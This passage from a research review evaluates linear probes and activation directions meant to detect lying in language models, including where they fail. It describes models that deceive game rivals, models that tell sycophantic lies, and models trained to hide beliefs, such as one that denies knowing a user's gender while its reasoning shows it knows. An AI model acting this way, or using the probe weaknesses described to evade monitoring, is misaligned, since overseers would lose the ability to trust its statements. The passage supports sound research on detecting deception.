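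For a version of Gemma-2-9B trained by reward to play the game, the ally-trained probe scored 0.006 for the true bit on rivals. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth. Jayabahu does not attribute the whole gain to separating the two labels, because the second probe also had about twice as many training examples. The second probe may also have read a retained copy of the bit, since the prompt states it.

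Hard negatives can also reveal that a unit is too broad when lies can be recognized by their wording. Al Zami and colleagues built a direction by subtracting a model's average activations in honest roles from its average activations in roles that falsely deny knowledge. On the dataset of denied knowledge, the direction flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and 0% of the honest claims to know the answer. It behaves like a detector for the model saying it doesn't know, and its precision looks tolerable only if honest denials are rare.

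The researchers then kept only replies that read "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The direction's AUROC was 0.712, while random directions scored as high as 0.733. The probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions scored 0.779, so it may carry some information beyond the wording. But the lies and honest denials answered different questions, so the topics could also explain its score.

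### Comparing the directions themselves

If two probes trained on different lies point in different directions, the model may represent those lies separately. The probes may also be detecting the same thing, because a network can contain many directions that all separate the same examples. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Socha and colleagues (2025) repeatedly removed a direction that predicted deception and looked for another. They found about 20 such directions in one 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in some larger ones.

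Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compare directions in a way that accounts for how much the activations actually vary. For two probe directions u and v, they calculate

similarity = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The close fit is partly built in, as Al Zami and colleagues point out. If one probe almost perfectly separates the test examples, correlation with its scores is already close to a measure of the other probe's performance.

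In Llama-3.3-70B, probes for five kinds of truth, such as definitions and facts about the world, worked well on one another's data. They scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets worked well on each, including the sycophantic lies. The low scores therefore show only that training on one kind of truth did not find a direction these lies share with the other data, not that the model lacks one.

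The same study offers some evidence that the model matters too. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version, which was trained further to act as an assistant. The probes' training examples covered the same topics for both versions, so the further training may have made the model represent sycophancy less like other falsehoods. But the researchers fitted new probes to each version, and refitting can create a difference. Jayabahu tested 14 sets of instructions on one unchanged Llama model. Probes refitted for each set scored between 0.08 and 1.00 on the rival task, while a single fixed probe scored between 0.88 and 1.00.

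### When the label is in dispute

Some errors depend on what the researcher counts as deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it is unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character is trying to deceive anyone. They also show that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, in which case a false reply may be sincere. A probe that fires on role-play is too broad only if the researcher's definition of deception excludes role-play.

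Two of the studies above give opposite labels to similar replies. Ying and colleagues tell a model to pretend to be dishonest and count its true statements as lies, because they violate what the user expects. von Klinski and colleagues tell a model to answer incorrectly and count its false answers as lies, because they contradict what it would normally say. A probe that perfectly detected false statements would have an AUROC of 1 under the second rule and 0 under the first. Retraining the probe can't settle which score is right, because the studies define "lie" differently.

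Cooney and colleagues tried to make the labels more reliable. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, and checked that each model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. One model reasoned that the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating her words into French, but told her that it did not know her gender. On these models, a probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' type had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest replies) of about 0.5, no better than chance. Another probe, which reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?", reached 0.65. Wrong labels are a less likely explanation for these errors, but the errors could still come from training the probes on lies that models told because a prompt asked them to.
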